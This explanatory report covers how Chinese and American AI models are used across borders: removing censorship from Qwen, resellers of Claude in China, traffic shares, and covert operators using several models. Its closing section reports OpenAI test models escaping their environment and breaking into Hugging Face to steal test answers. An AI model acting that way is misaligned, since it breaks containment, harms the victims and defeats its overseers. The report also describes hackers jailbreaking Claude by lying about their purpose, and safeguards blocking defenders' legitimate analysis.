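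By autumn 2026 several companies were doing the same with Qwen. Its models were the basis of 39% of all fine-tuned models created on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025, according to *Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF). CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* put Qwen's downloads at more than 3 billion in October 2026. Any political restriction in Qwen's weights can therefore carry over into other companies' products, whose users may not know they are using a model built on Alibaba's.

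*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports results from Hirundo, a company that sells such modifications. Interpretic AI released its modified Qwen on 31 October. The American company Nous Research followed in November with Arete-27B (*Introducing Arete-27B*, 2026).

| Original model | Modified and tested by | What the test counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
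| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Hirundo | Censored or party-aligned answers | 89.8% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Hirundo | Answers with censorship, bias or propaganda | 46.6% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Interpretic AI | Censored answers, in Chinese | 86.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Nous Research | Answers adopting the Chinese state's account | 22% | 0.9% |

In every row, the company that made the modified model also tested it. Hirundo and Nous Research wrote their own questions. Interpretic used 113 politically sensitive questions from Pan and Xu's set, which is better, but another language model judged the answers. Interpretic does not say which model or whether a person checked its judgements. As of 1 November, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* had found no independent replication of Interpretic's or Hirundo's figures.

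The last two rows describe the same original model, but the results before modification differ by a factor of four. Interpretic asked only in Chinese and counted censorship. Nous Research drew its prompts from English-language sources and counted answers that took the state's side, so an answer that merely left out the facts did not count. Buyers therefore can't use these percentages to compare the companies' products. The large drops within each test are more persuasive. The drop Interpretic reports, from 98 censored answers to 4, is too big for a somewhat unreliable judge to have produced by chance.

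As Interpretic cautions, fewer refusals do not guarantee correct answers. Nous Research measured accuracy separately, by checking whether each answer stated two to four required facts. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average score rose from 2.32 to 2.98, a modest gain compared with the near disappearance of propaganda. The unmodified Chinese model GLM 5.3 scored slightly higher, at 3.10, although 15% of its answers adopted the state's account. The company does not claim to have remedied every behaviour linked to the modified model's original viewpoint. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) found that some Chinese models criticise their government without modification.

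Hirundo also measured an effect outside political conversation by having Qwen3-Coder write the same web service many times, changing only the customer named in the instructions. Standard attacks broke into 70% of the apps written for an American defence contractor and 59% of those written for a Chinese one. After the modification, neither this gap nor two similar ones remained statistically significant. But in another comparison, the modified model still wrote more vulnerable apps for the American contractor than for a neutral customer.

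Luria presents the result as proof that the weakness is in the weights and that removing the model's political alignment fixes it. Hirundo ran the model itself, so the weights are the likely source. The link to political alignment is less certain, since retraining can change several behaviours at once. Hirundo also chose the task with the clearest gap out of 11, which tends to exaggerate the effect. It acknowledges that it can't tell whether anyone created the gap on purpose.

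Restrictions in Qwen's weights have also ended up in other companies' filters. Some companies use small "decision models" to judge which requests their AI systems should allow, and many of these are built on Qwen. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) reports Hirundo's test of 496 pairs of comparable requests, one about China and one not. On a 100-point scale, a decision model from Perplexity, the maker of R1 1776, rated the requests about China 16 points more deserving of restriction. OpenAI's decision model showed almost no difference. Hirundo sells a patch that, by its own measurement, reduced the bias by 46% to 82% in the 17 models it modified.

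Researchers with no commercial interest in these models describe more difficulty. Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI*, which summarises several China Media Project studies, reports that developers who build on Chinese models have struggled to remove the official guidance. Versions of DeepSeek that governments outside China had tried to retrain could still give problematic answers on subjects such as Taiwan. Retraining can also add restrictions. One version made in India refused to answer questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi and would not accept any criticism of his government.

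## 2024 to 2026: who uses the other side's models, and why

Few people retrain a model to get around its restrictions, and far more use the other country's models as they are. OpenAI and Anthropic do not serve mainland China, so users there get around the access limits by buying access to American models from unofficial resellers. These customers mostly want better help with programming. Users elsewhere reach Chinese models through apps, hosting companies and routing services, and the American companies that adopt them mostly want to save money. Some users in both countries switch because a model refuses their requests, but nobody has measured how many.

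### American models in China

In *How to Use Banned US Models in China*, written for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab reported finding Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT on sale on Taobao in spring 2025. China's firewall blocked all three, but the government had explicitly banned only ChatGPT. Sellers advertised Claude openly and disguised their ChatGPT listings. Some Chinese companies still had official access. Microsoft's Azure cloud offered them OpenAI's models from data centres abroad, and Anthropic accepted Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries it served.

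One seller charged 199 yuan ($27) a month for an official Claude Pro account, more than Anthropic's price of $20. An account on a mirror site, which relays questions to Claude, cost 65 yuan ($9). The most popular Claude seller had made more than 50,000 sales. Many reviews came from computing students, some of whom credited Claude with getting them through a course or into a PhD programme. Many sellers had spent years topping up game accounts and helping customers get around other regional limits. One had traded on Taobao for 14 years and also sold antivirus software.

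A year later Qian (2026) described the part of the market that serves software developers. A "transfer station" is an overseas server that passes a developer's requests to Anthropic as if they were its own, and takes payment in yuan. Stations usually charged one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. That is about a seventh of the official price, and some stations charged a tenth. Customers included professors, students, hobbyists, technology workers and companies. Different people supply the accounts, run the servers and resell access to individuals, so when Anthropic shuts down one operator, another can replace it within hours.

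A transfer station gets a user past Anthropic's country limit but doesn't remove any refusals, because relayed requests still go through Anthropic's filters and the model itself. It does weaken Anthropic's account rules, since the company sees the station's server instead of the user, and a suspended customer can keep using the model through another account. Qian points out that a station could hide terrorists as easily as students.

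### What the buyers actually get

Prices are low for several reasons. Some operators split one subscription among many users or resell discounts meant for students and companies. Some accounts are paid for with stolen credit cards, though Qian could not establish how many. Operators can also cheat customers by charging for an expensive model and supplying a cheaper one.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested for this kind of substitution. Among papers accepted at two leading AI conferences in 2024, they found 92 projects whose published code called a commercial model, and 21 of these used an unofficial reseller. They then searched other public code for the same web addresses and identified 17 resellers used in 187 papers, most of them by researchers in places such as China where official access is restricted. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services,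 and four had closed before the paper was finished.

The researchers then bought access to eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek through each of three popular resellers, and compared the answers with those from the official services. On a test of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's official service and about 37% through the resellers. They also used fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its answers to carefully chosen prompts. Of the 24 combinations of model and reseller, 11 failed this check and another three differed substantially from the official model.

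A fingerprint is probabilistic evidence of which model is running, and a poor score could have other causes, such as an unstable service. The three resellers may not be typical of the other 14. But a drop of more than 46 points on a medical test is serious whatever the cause, and a customer who sees only one version can't easily notice it.

Substitution can also defeat the purpose of switching. Qian reports that, in the worst case, a customer who pays for Claude may receive GLM or Qwen under Claude's name. Someone who bought access to escape Chinese political restrictions could then get a model with those restrictions in its weights. Zhang and colleagues found that safety varied too, with the resold models' answers ranging from slightly less harmful than the official model's to nearly twice as harmful on their scale.

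Every request and answer also passes through the reseller's server, and a programmer's may include an employer's code. Some Chinese developers told Qian that operators make their real profit by selling logs of this traffic, because other companies can train models on them. Qian found collections of Claude's reasoning on Hugging Face with no clear origin, but could not verify that resellers systematically sell their customers' logs.

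### Anthropic's ownership rule and the ministry's warning

On 5 September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions such as China. The rule applies wherever the organisation operates, so a Chinese company can no longer get access through a subsidiary in Singapore. In April 2026 Anthropic also began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie.

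These measures go much further than the lists of supported countries from 2023 and 2024, but they haven't visibly raised the price of resold access. Qian found a rate of about one yuan per dollar's worth of tokens both before and after the ownership rule. The second survey came only weeks after the identity checks began, too early to judge their effect. Service may also have worsened at the same price if resellers now substitute cheaper models more often. According to WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, Anthropic also works to detect and disrupt the networks that resell Claude.

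China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main intelligence agency, published a warning about transfer stations on 8 June 2026. In the notice, translated by the newsletter Sinocism, the ministry acknowledged that the stations offer one account for many models, low prices, easy payment and a way around restrictions on foreign models. The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) describes the dangers as leaked data, illicit data trading, substituted models and hidden software that could spy on developers' computers. None of these dangers concerns the political content of American models' answers to Chinese users. The ministry advised developers to choose authorised platforms.

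Transfer stations are illegal under the Chinese rules that require AI services to register. Qian found that small operators usually escape punishment but that larger ones face more risk. Like Carnegie, she thinks Beijing sees little political danger in chatbots. MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) takes the ministry's warning as a sign that Beijing is extending its scrutiny from model developers to the services that connect users with models. Both views could be right, since the government may worry more about code and personal data leaving the country than about political answers coming in.

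### Why Chinese users pay for American models

Programming is the best-supported motive for using the other side's models. Academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies told WIRED that they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. The Star reports that in June 2026 American models held the top six places in a coding ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max was the highest-placed Chinese model.

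In 2025 many users also found DeepSeek's app too busy to answer, and people used to ChatGPT had little patience with this. Others complained about refusals. The app rejected any question containing "CCP", the initials of the Chinese Communist Party, including a request for a list of the party's economic experts. Users on the social network RedNote said it refused questions about travel plans and careers. One person told DeepSeek that they had finished an exam and missed it, and got a refusal.

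These complaints show that refusals can drive people away from a Chinese app, but not necessarily to an American model. Some RedNote users said Tencent's Yuanbao, a Chinese app that can run DeepSeek's model, refused less often, so someone who only wanted to escape DeepSeek's filter had a legal alternative in China. Political restrictions also rarely interfere with ordinary programming, which is what developers who use transfer stations mostly do.

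Some buyers use American models' answers to train their own models, a practice known as distillation. Security Affairs' *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* describes an American advisory from September 2026 that accuses Chinese AI companies, including StepFun and MiniMax, of doing this on a large scale, partly through transfer stations. Anthropic had reported in February that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Qian doesn't dispute that distillation happens, but argues that the American government and Anthropic mistake a broad consumer market for an operation run by a few laboratories.

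### Chinese models abroad

The most detailed usage figures for Chinese models come from OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to hundreds of AI models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, covers the service's records of more than 100 trillion tokens. Chinese open-weight models had as little as 1.2% of weekly traffic in late 2024. Over the following year they averaged about 13% and reached nearly 30% in some weeks.

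*Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reported a much higher figure in February 2026. According to the website Aigazine, the 61% covers only the ten most-used models, where Chinese systems processed 5.3 trillion of roughly 8.7 trillion tokens. The earlier 1.2% is a share of all traffic, so the two figures are not comparable.

Two later Yicai Global reports also give the total traffic, *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) for September and *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) for November. The last two shares in the table are minimums because they exclude any Chinese models outside the top of the ranking.

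| Period | Chinese models' share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024, lowest week | 1.2% (open-weight models only) | All tokens |
| November 2024 to November 2025 | About 13% on average (open-weight models only) | All tokens |
| One week in February 2026 | 61% | Tokens of the ten most-used models |
| 7 to 13 September 2026 | At least 48% | All tokens |
| 16 to 22 November 2026 | At least 53% | All tokens |

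In November, two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash accounted for 80 of the 111 trillion tokens on which the last figure is based. By then Chinese models had led American ones for 30 weeks in a row, since around the start of May. They had also led in February but lost that lead in between.

American models' share fell while total traffic grew, so they didn't necessarily lose users. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) puts total traffic at 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. The three American models among the top nine in mid-November together processed 19 trillion tokens, more than three times what the whole platform had handled in a week a year earlier.

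American companies also keep most of the revenue from demanding work. Closed models, most of which are American, still received nearly three quarters of the money spent on OpenRouter in 2026. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026), an article on the Chinese state site China.org.cn, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of the spending on building software, the largest category, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%.

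OpenRouter's figures also leave out the apps that most people use, companies' direct contracts with model makers, cloud platforms and self-hosted models. Customers outside the United States accounted for more than half of its usage in 2025, so its totals do not measure American adoption. Park (2026) cites a narrower CNBC analysis of companies' use of the platform. Chinese models accounted for 4.5% of the tokens companies used in the first half of 2025, then at least 30% in every week from 8 February 2026 to early July, with a peak of 46%.

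Downloads give some idea of the use that OpenRouter doesn't record. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted downloads of about 1,500 leading open-weight models. The cumulative total for Chinese models overtook the American total by August 2025 and was more than 400 million ahead by March 2026. These counts don't measure the number of users, because one company may download a model many times, or download it once and serve thousands of people.

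*Meet the American techies* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) cites an estimate that Moonshot's Kimi app was downloaded more than 930,000 times in the week after the company released its K3 model in July 2026, three times the previous week's number. Fewer than a tenth of the downloads were in the United States. These figures do not show how many people kept using the app.

### Price, speed and privacy

The companies that explain their choice usually mention price first. Lindy, an American startup, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive told CNBC that this saves millions of dollars, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase also cited cost as its reason for switching. Curt Meinhold, who founded the digital legacy company LilyList, uses DeepSeek to find sales leads and told Chan and O'Brien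 that the vast majority of people don't need Anthropic's best models.

Prices can differ hugely: Park gives $0.14 per million input tokens for DeepSeek V4 Flash and $5.00 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This compares a budget model with a flagship, but an OpenRouter employee put the usual saving from Chinese open-weight models at 60% to 90%. The saving matters most for agents, programs that call a model repeatedly and may do so a hundred times in one job. The average agent request on OpenRouter in October 2026 contained 86,200 tokens. At Park's prices, reading that much text once would cost about 43 cents with GPT-5.5 and just over one cent with V4 Flash, before any discount for text the model has already processed.

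Speed is another reason to switch. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, moved many of his daily tasks to Kimi K3 within days of its release because it seemed "snappier" than Claude Fable.

Privacy affects how people use Chinese models more than whether they choose them. Many American startups run the models through hosting companies so that their data stays in the United States, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). A company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers also keeps its data away from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it could do the same with an American open-weight model.

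Access limits can send American users to Chinese models too. In June 2026, US export controls took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for more than two weeks, and China's Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the same month. Anastasios Angelopoulos, head of the model-testing company Arena, told Chan and O'Brien that restricting an American model can immediately create an opening for a Chinese one. Any users who switched during those weeks were responding to the export controls rather than to a model refusing their requests.

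### Does censorship put users off?

ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* found that Western enthusiasts were mostly indifferent to the political restrictions in Chinese models. On a Reddit forum about DeepSeek, users told others to stop asking about Tiananmen and said they wanted an equally good product for less money. Carl Franzen, executive editor of the technology site VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that businesses use models to answer questions such as where a customer's order is. A company that uses a model this way may never see it refuse a question on political grounds.

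Forum posts and one editor's opinion can't establish how most users think, but the growth in traffic suggests that censorship puts off few of OpenRouter's customers. Some users may not notice it. When researchers at the University of Southern California asked DeepSeek R1 more than 600 politically sensitive questions, it refused outright to answer fewer than 2% of them. Siyi Zhou, one of the researchers, told ChinaFile that propaganda and answers that didn't address the question were more common than refusals.

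Yaqiu Wang of the University of Chicago calls this indifference short-sighted. She argues that political censorship affects the text a model learns from, so false information can spread into its answers on other subjects. Hirundo's tests of Qwen's code offer some support for an effect beyond politics, though it is uncertain whether the results are linked to political training.

### Fewer refusals

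Some people choose open-weight models because they refuse less. Hugging Face's security team is a clear example, and OpenRouter's data suggest that the group is much larger. Roleplay, meaning interactive fiction and conversation with invented characters, made up about 52% of the traffic to open-weight models in 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that roleplay users choose these models partly because content filters restrict the models less. Some roleplay prompts were labelled by an automated classifier as adult content, which many hosted services limit.

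Demand for roleplay did not mainly benefit Chinese companies, however. Roleplay made up about a third of the traffic to Chinese open-weight models, while programming and technology together made up 39%. In May 2025 closed models handled about 70% of all roleplay traffic, open-weight models from outside China 22% and Chinese ones 8%. By late 2025 closed models had fallen to 42% and non-Chinese open-weight models had risen to 43%, which leaves about 15% for the Chinese ones. The Chinese share is uncertain, because a caption in the same study describes Chinese and non-Chinese open-weight models as roughly equal. By the more detailed figures, most of the users who left closed models went to non-Chinese open-weight models. They may have wanted public weights and loose filters and cared little about the country of origin.

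ChinaFile also found Reddit users complaining that OpenAI's chatbots would not recite copyrighted lyrics or summarise plots that mention suicide. These posts are weak evidence that people switch models, because the users were mainly arguing that American models are restricted too, and people complain about refusals much more often than they abandon a product over them.

### Local knowledge

A model may also be useful because it has more information about the user's country. Gazzetta's *DeepSeek's double life* describes a test of DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Gemini on five situations that Chinese workers might face, including illegal overtime at a technology company in Hangzhou and a protest by delivery drivers.

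DeepSeek blocked direct questions about strikes and independent unions. When the researchers reworded their questions, it gave detailed advice on how colleagues could agree on demands and protect their representatives from retaliation. For the overtime case, it also supplied addresses and phone numbers of local labour offices without being asked.

ChatGPT discussed the same subjects freely, but the petitions and emails it drafted were generic. It recommended contacting Yirenping, an organisation that had shut down years earlier, and China Labor Watch, which operates from abroad. Gazzetta warns that trying to reach such groups could bring a worker under government surveillance. Gemini gave current legal information and clearly explained why the authorities had crushed a 2018 campaign for a union at the company Jasic, but it kept advising workers to consult a lawyer, whom most could not afford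 or safely trust.

Gazzetta says explicitly that it does not conclude DeepSeek is better. DeepSeek's answers varied when the researchers repeated a question, and some information stayed out of reach however they asked. A worker in trouble has less time than a researcher to keep trying, and the attempts may leave a record that identifies the worker. The comparison was also uneven, since Gazzetta describes repeated rewording with DeepSeek but not with the other two models. Nor does it report checking the addresses and phone numbers. Still, an American model's willingness to answer did not help when its advice was out of date. A Chinese worker who switched to ChatGPT would have received an answer instead of a refusal, but following it could have been dangerous.

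### What traffic cannot show about motive

OpenRouter's figures show which models people used, but not why. The 2025 study relied on records of each request's time, length and model, without access to the text of prompts or answers. Its subject categories came from a classifier applied to about 0.25% of prompts. If an account calls Claude and then GLM a minute later, Claude may have refused the request, but it may also have been slow or too expensive, or the customer may have been comparing the two.

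Token counts are also a poor measure of how many people switch models after a refusal. In November 2026, agents sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens but made 21% of its requests. A person who copies a refused question into another model adds perhaps a few thousand tokens, while one long programming job can add millions. Refusals could therefore lead a noticeable share of people to switch while barely changing the token totals.

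The missing traffic is probably not a random sample, because someone with a harmful purpose has good reason to self-host a model, where no company logs the requests. A small self-hosted model may be enough for a simple task. The Chinese resale market is just as hard to measure, because Anthropic sees the resellers' accounts and not their customers. Qian suggests that some of this use is counted as Singapore's in Anthropic's statistics, since Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026. But Singapore is also rich and has many technology companies, so its ranking alone cannot show how many of those users were in China.

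## 2025 and early 2026: covert operators combine American and Chinese models

A user's prompts sometimes show why they moved from one model to another, which traffic figures can't. Since February 2024 OpenAI has published reports on accounts it banned for surveillance, hacking, scams and covert influence operations, which are campaigns that hide who is behind them. Its investigators can read what these users typed into ChatGPT but can't see what they did with DeepSeek or a model on their own machines, so they usually learn about other models only when a user mentions one or pastes in its output. OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish, so the reports don't show how common it is to combine models.

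### February 2025: a surveillance tool

In February 2025 OpenAI described a group of accounts, probably run from China, that it named "Peer Review". The operators used ChatGPT to draft sales pitches for a tool called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. They said it collected posts from platforms such as X, Facebook and Telegram and looked for calls to protest about human rights in China. They also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. OpenAI could not verify any of this.

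One account used ChatGPT to debug the tool's code. The model that appeared most often in the code was a small version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. It ran through Ollama, a program for self-hosting models. The same account mentioned Qwen and an unspecified DeepSeek model, but OpenAI does not describe either as part of the surveillance tool. On this evidence, the operators combined two American models.

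OpenAI reports no refusal in this case, so the operators may have had other reasons for choosing Llama. OpenAI's policies forbid using its models for unauthorised monitoring of people, and sending a constant stream of dissidents' posts to ChatGPT would have risked a ban. A self-hosted model has no account to ban and no charge per request. Axios pointed out that operators may move more of their work to self-hosted models as those models improve, which would make the work harder to detect.

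### October 2025: prompts for other companies' models

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that the operators it caught increasingly appeared to use several models. It had disrupted more than 40 networks by then but did not say how many of them used several models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt had already shown in 2024 that two models together could complete harmful tasks that neither completed alone.

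One group of Chinese-language accounts overlapped with known hacking groups whose targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American think tanks and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. The operators used ChatGPT to write phishing emails and to research how DeepSeek could automate more of the work, apparently including the choice of targets. OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead with the automation or, if so, which model they used. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) stated more firmly that the operators wanted to run the automation on DeepSeek.

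Cost could explain these operators' interest in DeepSeek, since mass phishing takes many requests. Secrecy could also explain it, if they planned to host the model themselves. A refusal by ChatGPT is not the obvious reason, because they were already using it to draft their emails.

In two Russian cases, operators combined models for a different purpose, probably to use the best tool for each job, as many ordinary users do. The operators of "Stop News" had ChatGPT write scripts for short news videos about Africa, and then write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video model, which OpenAI could not identify. In the other case, which OpenAI published in February 2026, a user asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini and to alter a picture that Gemini had apparently made.

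The October report also mentions an actor who may have switched from one American company's model to another's after a ban. OpenAI disrupted an influence operation in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic exposed another that turned out to involve the same actor. That order of events fits a move from ChatGPT to Claude, though the actor may have used both from the start.

In one case, ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's openly malicious requests, but the developer kept using it for code that also has legitimate uses.

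### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

The case closest to switching models after a refusal began in mid-October 2025. Sanae Takaichi, who has since become Japan's first female prime minister, had publicly criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. A user OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation to discredit her.

The user already had a six-part outline. Operators would post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi, and use fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents to complain to Japanese politicians about her stance on immigration. They would generate online pressure over the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings and stir up anger about American tariffs. They would also spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

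ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user sent no more requests until the end of October, when they asked it to polish a status report on the campaign. The report covered the first five parts of the outline and left out Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support and had launched hashtags, including one that means "right-wing symbiont".

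OpenAI's investigators searched for that hashtag and found small numbers of posts using it on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, starting in late October. The posts included memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and the effect of American tariffs on Japanese farming. Many of the accounts were only days or weeks old. In November the investigators found the same memes under a slightly different hashtag in more natural Japanese. One YouTube channel had used both versions for the same video, which suggests the operators had corrected their own mistake.

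OpenAI observed the request, the refusal, the later status report and the public posts, and inferred from them that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The inference is strong because a rare hashtag from a private report appeared on public websites in the right weeks, alongside the themes in the user's outline.

### Did another model replace ChatGPT?

The user's other status reports described a much larger programme of "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese government. By the user's account, the programme used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, and relied mainly on locally run open-weight models, especially Chinese ones. The user said local teams had tried out DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this.

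None of these claims is specifically about the Takaichi campaign. Teams with access to DeepSeek and Qwen could easily have given those models the request that ChatGPT refused, but OpenAI found no evidence that anyone did.

The operators may not have needed a replacement for ChatGPT. The user had worked out six themes before asking it for help, and five of them appeared in the status report. The operation also had plenty of people to do the work. One report claimed 300 operators in a single province, working on Chinese and foreign platforms.

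The best sign of another AI tool is a Pixiv account where four of the five cartoons were labeled AI-generated. OpenAI did not think its own models had made them, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 generate only text, so the cartoons must have come from another program. OpenAI does not report that the user ever asked ChatGPT for cartoons, so even this tool may not have been used for anything ChatGPT had refused to do.

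OpenAI has since described the evidence more confidently than it did at first. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which OpenAI published in June, says that China's strategy "emphasizes the use of locally deployed Chinese open-weights models" and cites the company's February findings. Those findings came from one user's descriptions of colleagues' work. The user may have been well placed to know, but may also have exaggerated the teams' use of AI to impress superiors.

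### What the refusal achieved

OpenAI found almost no audience for the campaign. By 28 November, none of the videos it checked on the YouTube channel had more than four views. Posts on X and Pixiv typically got no response, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. These figures exclude posts that had already disappeared. By the user's count, platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days.

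The refusal was probably not the reason for this, since better writing seldom determines how far a covert campaign spreads. In another case in OpenAI's February report, a Russian operator used one prompt to generate seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The tweet from an account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views, while the one from an account with 827 followers got 57. The Chinese user's wider programme also had trouble finding an audience. The user recorded more than 50,000 posts by one unit on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments.

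The refusal denied the user a stronger model's help with planning, but this probably made little difference, since the outline was already detailed and the campaign kept most of it. The user also continued to edit status reports with ChatGPT on the same account.

The refused request gave the investigators a dated copy of the plan that they could compare with the later report and the public posts. The posts led them to an X account that had also attacked the dissident Li Ying, known as Teacher Li, and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders in January 2025. Another of the user's prompts described a website that OpenAI had linked in 2024 to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence operation.

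OpenAI has most of this evidence because the user came back. If it had banned the account in mid-October, it would have had the plan but not the report or the hashtag. A company that bans an account at the first refusal may learn less about an operation, although leaving the account open lets the operator keep getting help. An operator who does everything on a self-hosted model leaves the AI company no evidence.

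Russian operators have exposed themselves in the same way, though no model is reported to have refused their requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how investigators traced ChatGPT-written posts promoting an "International Burke Institute" to a website where 34 of the 36 articles they sampled were copied from elsewhere. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes Russian operators who appeared to use ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. Those reports helped OpenAI connect Russia with campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to it, so using a hosted model can expose an operation even when operators use it only for paperwork.

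### Later cases in 2026

Some Chinese influence operators kept using American models. The two campaigns in OpenAI's June report were about American technology policy, and both used ChatGPT to write comments and make images. One blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, and the other attacked American tariffs. The operators reached ChatGPT through VPNs, although they could have downloaded Qwen legally and for free. OpenAI could not determine why they chose an American model. They may have wanted more natural English or better pictures.

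ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying for the first of these groups. OpenAI does not report whether the group then tried another model. Most of the two campaigns' posts got little or no response, much like the posts about Takaichi.

AI models also comply with many covert requests. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian operators in the October case used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. An operator who can get such material from ChatGPT has little reason to switch to another model.

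The strongest evidence that one group used both American and Chinese models comes from a cyber-espionage campaign that the security company Hunt.io discovered in June 2026. According to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026), the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, together with DeepSeek's V4 Pro model. Their targets included government bodies in Thailand and Afghanistan, companies in Taiwan, and financial firms in Europe, Australia and Asia. Hunt.io found the operators' own logs on 13 servers in Hong Kong, so it could examine the operation directly, whereas OpenAI usually sees only the operators' ChatGPT use.

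Other researchers have found similar activity. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine tasks to AI, though other changes may have contributed. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which relays a WIRED story, describes four groups that used both companies' models and often got past the safeguards by lying about the purpose of the work.

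That deception is jailbreaking rather than switching models. The published reports on these attacks do not show that the hackers gave DeepSeek tasks Claude had refused. The hackers may have divided the work by price or ability, or kept a second model ready in case Anthropic closed their accounts.

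## Summer 2026: security defenders refused by American models turn to Chinese ones

The clearest case of people turning to another country's model because of a refusal involves security defenders. Hugging Face did so while investigating a break-in it suffered in July 2026. Other defenders reported similar refusals in the following weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic already ran vetted access programmes, which loosen safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the company has checked, and both have since reorganised them.

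### The Hugging Face investigation

Over the weekend of 11 July, AI models that OpenAI was testing with reduced cyber safeguards escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to steal the test's answers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. Five days later OpenAI (2026) identified them as its own.

The intruders left a log of more than 17,000 actions. The team needed to put these in order, find out which passwords and access keys the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. It gave the job to AI agents that read the whole log. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, explained for the training organisation SANS that the evidence was confusing because the intruding agents had filled it with their own commentary and some of their test code looked just like malicious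 software. Hugging Face couldn't tell the test code from malicious software, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

The team first sent its requests to leading models through their makers' APIs. The requests had to include the attack commands the team wanted explained, often with the code that had broken into its systems, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. Hugging Face did not name the models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable but doesn't give a source.

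The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines and finished in hours work that it said usually takes days. Self-hosting also kept the attack data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company. Hugging Face did not report how much time it lost on the blocked requests.

Some news reports gave GLM-5.2 too much credit. In *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, Soni and Singh wrote for Reuters that Hugging Face used the model to rein in the intruder. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini (2026) reported that it helped detect the attack. In its disclosure, Hugging Face mentions GLM-5.2 only for analyzing the log, and says that a monitoring system using an unnamed language model raised the alarm.

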